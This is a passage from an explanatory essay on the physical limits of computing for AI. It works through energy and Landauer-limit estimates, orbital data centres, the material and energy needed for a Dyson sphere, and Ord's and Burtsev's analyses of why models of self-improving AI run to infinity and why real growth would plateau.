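This figure is of no practical use for designing chips or data centres. To reach it, the computer would have to use all the energy in its mass for computing, whereas in a real computer nearly all of that energy remains in the mass of the atoms. The energy is about as much as all the sunlight that reaches Earth in half a second. Releasing it inside a litre would turn the computer into a fireball at hundreds of millions of degrees, and the machine would have to control every particle of it. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone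 will ever reach these limits. His result shows that the limit on computing is finite and extremely high.

### From one data centre to the Sun

Engineering estimates usually start from energy instead. Forethought made the following estimates of how far effective compute could grow before reaching physical limits.

| | Orders of magnitude | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 5 to learn as efficiently as people do, about 7 to improve on that |
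| Chips | 6 | From 10^13 FLOP per joule to the Landauer limit |
| Energy captured on Earth | 5 | AI's share of electricity could grow 100-fold, and solar power could multiply the energy people capture by 3,000 |
| Energy captured in space | 9 | Collectors could capture a billion times more by taking in the Sun's whole output |

Together they total 32 orders of magnitude. Forethought calls its paper a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

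The software figure is the hardest to believe. It would cut the computing needed to train Forethought's 10^29-FLOP model to 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in less than two minutes. The figure for energy on Earth is physically possible but extreme. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, which would leave little for farms and forests.

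A more modest calculation is to take 1% of that sunlight. About 1.7 × 10^17 watts reach Earth, so 1% is 1.7 × 10^15 watts. At the Landauer limit,

1.7 × 10^15 × 3 × 10^19 ≈ 5 × 10^34 FLOP/s,

and dividing by 10^15 FLOP/s gives 5 × 10^19 brains, or about six billion for every person alive. The table sets this beside Colossus 2 and the whole Sun.

| | Watts | FLOP per joule | FLOP/s | Brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
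| Colossus 2 at peak speed | 9.5 × 10^8 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.1 million |
| 1% of Earth's sunlight, 2026 chips | 1.7 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^27 | 2 trillion |
| 1% of Earth's sunlight, Landauer limit | 1.7 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^19 |
| The whole Sun, Landauer limit | 3.8 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^19 | 10^46 | 10^31 |

The second row is the most useful because it assumes no progress in chips. Its computing power would be enough for DeepMind's test almost seven times over, even if each brain took 10^21 FLOP/s. The computing power in the third row would take about 23 days to perform the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's estimate for evolution, compared with around 1.6 million years with 2026 chips.

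These figures are generous in several ways:

- **Panels.** The sunlight rows assume that every watt reaches a chip. One per cent of the sunlight is what falls on about five million square kilometres, more than half the area of the Sahara, and good panels turn only about a fifth of it into electricity.
- **Memory.** The table counts only arithmetic. If each brain needs one byte for each of its 10^14 synapses, it needs 100 terabytes, or about 25 grams of the densest memory cards. For 5 × 10^19 brains, the cards would weigh about 10^18 kilograms, over 500,000 times the world's yearly production of steel.
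- **Delay.** Light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross Earth's orbit. Collectors around the Sun could run a huge number of separate minds, but a single fast mind would have to fit in a much smaller space.
- **Waste heat.** All the energy that chips use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly collect energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. But if 1.7 × 10^15 watts came from fusion or from satellites beaming power down, it would add about 3.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

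In the third row, memory limits computing more than energy does, so manufactured hardware would probably run out long before sunlight did. This limit doesn't affect DeepMind's test, because memory for 300,000 brains would weigh about 7.5 tonnes.

### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put data centres in space to avoid the limits on land and power. In a suitable orbit, a solar panel is in sunlight almost all the time. Google estimates that a panel there could produce up to eight times as much energy a year as the same panel on the ground.

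In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for groups of satellites that carry AI chips and exchange data by laser, with two test satellites due by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US government for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

By then, very little computing hardware had been launched into space. In May 2025 a Chinese project launched twelve satellites that can together perform about 5 × 10^15 operations a second, as much as a few H100s. In November the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 and used it to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare. Colossus 2 has about a million times as much computing power as Starcloud's satellite.

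The main dispute is about cost. Suppose an orbital data centre weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt, roughly the ratio for SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites. One using as much power as Colossus 2 would weigh about 19,000 tonnes. At $3,600 a kilogram, a typical recent price, launching it would cost $68 billion, almost twice what Colossus 2 cost to build. Google expects launch prices to fall to about $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would cut the launch cost to $3.8 billion.

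An orbital data centre would save less on electricity than enthusiasts suggest. At $60 a megawatt-hour, running Colossus 2 at full power for five years would use about $2.5 billion of electricity, a small fraction of what its chips cost. Even at the lower launch price, an orbital data centre would therefore save little or no money. Its main attraction may be that it doesn't have to wait for a grid connection or planning permission.

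Critics also say that cooling will be a problem, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate its heat. An ideal surface at 20 °C gives off

5.67 × 10^-8 × 293^4 ≈ 420 watts per square metre,

or 840 watts from a panel that radiates on both sides. A data centre like Colossus 2 would need at least 1.1 square kilometres of such panels. The International Space Station's main cooling system handles about 70 kilowatts, some 13,500 times less.

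The same data centre would also need about three square kilometres of solar panels, and if engineers can build those, they can probably build the radiators. Hotter radiators could be smaller, and spreading the chips over thousands of satellites would spread out the heat. Repairs may be a harder problem, since a technician can't replace a failed chip in orbit. Radiation also damages chips, but when Google tested its AI chips in a proton beam, their memory withstood more than the dose Google expects over five years in orbit.

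### What it would take to use the whole Sun

The last nine orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate would require a Dyson sphere, usually designed as a swarm of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Denain and Ho (2026) complain that people often predict Dyson spheres a few years after AI takes over AI research, yet almost nobody has worked out what building one would involve.

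Denain and Ho don't give an estimate either. They propose that researchers define a technology precisely, state what the AI workers can do and how many there are, and calculate how long the work would take. They know of one public example, by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build. He found that its capacity could double in weeks. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg had earlier worked through how to take planets apart for material, but without assumptions about AI.

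A sphere of solar collectors with the radius of Earth's orbit would have an area of about 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. At one kilogram per square metre, the collectors would use about 85% of Mercury's mass. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity would take at least 1.8 × 10^30 joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in about 80 minutes, while humanity would take nearly three billion years to use it at the present rate.

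Builders would therefore have to use the first collectors to power the construction of the next, and the time needed would depend on how quickly the collectors could multiply. A billionfold increase takes 30 doublings, which would last two and a half years if capacity doubled every month and three centuries if it doubled every ten years. Binder's result suggests that solar panels on Earth could double quickly, but mining a planet with no air or water and surface temperatures above 400 °C would pose different problems. The speed of construction doesn't affect whether superhuman AI is possible, because the builders in these scenarios are already superhuman.

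### Why the curves run to infinity

Some models of self-improving AI seem to need more than the whole Sun, because in them AI's abilities become infinite on a particular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains where the infinity comes from. The usual models use a growth equation of the form

dA/dt = kA^r,

where A measures the AI's ability or efficiency and k and r are constants. The equation says that better AI improves faster. If r is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest, and A is finite at every date. If r is greater than 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which A goes to infinity.

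If r is 2, k is 0.1 per year and A starts at 1, then A = 1/(1 − 0.1t). A reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years. At ten years the denominator is zero, so the formula gives no value.

An r above 1 can arise quite naturally. If AI does the research and its programs become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Two effects work against this. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number multiplies output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, at a rate β. In a common model,

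r = 1 + λ − β.

If λ = 0.8, the curve runs to infinity when β = 0.5 (r = 1.3) but not when β = 1 (r = 0.8). Measurements of these numbers are too rough to show which case describes the real process.

For a general growth law dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). If f(A) always stays positive, the curve has a vertical asymptote exactly when all these times add up to a finite total:

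∫ dA/f(A) < ∞,

where the integral runs from the starting level to infinity. Growth can be faster than exponential and still fail this test. For example, f(A) = A log A makes A grow as an exponential of an exponential, but it takes for ever to reach infinity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who is famous for predicting a "singularity", preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

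### Why a real process stops

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but developers build AI in generations. Ord calls the time from one improvement to the next the generation time. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, such as a day, there can be only finitely many generations before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite however large those amounts are.

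Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires two things. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up to more than any limit. In a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

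2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

This model works like the accelerating Turing machine, except that each step is a new generation of computers. It reaches infinity only on the assumption that people or machines can do infinitely many things in four years.

Real generation times are unlikely to shrink towards zero. Ord notes that an AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving how a model trains takes months, and developing a new way of making chips takes decades. Without the slower improvements, there is soon nothing left to gain from the faster ones.

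*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit using a different method. It defines a number R that works like the reproduction number of a disease. If R is above 1, each improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next round of development. More chips and researchers speed this up only to a point, because the growth rate of an improvement's effects cannot exceed ln R divided by the length of a development cycle. With R = 2 and a cycle of six months, the effects can double at most once every six months. As AI approaches the limit of what its methods can achieve, further progress gets harder, R falls below 1 and the self-amplifying growth ends.

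The level of A has limits too. Ord lists several places where growth might stop, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and a shortage of training data. If AI passed all of those, it would still have only one star to draw on, and expanding to others would be slow. He thinks a likely course is exponential growth at human speed, then faster-than-exponential growth as AI takes over the research, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

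An infinite value on a graph can mean very little. If A is the average time an AI works before making a mistake, A becomes infinite when the AI stops making mistakes on that kind of task. Even a reliable program for filling in tax returns might meet that condition.

If A measures computing, a literal singularity would need an infinite amount of it, and even the Sun's entire power output would support only about 10^46 FLOP/s at the Landauer limit. But if superhuman AI meant reaching A = 100 in the example with r = 2, the curve would get there after 9.9 years, while everything in the model is still finite, and the AI would remain superhuman even if growth stopped for good the next day.
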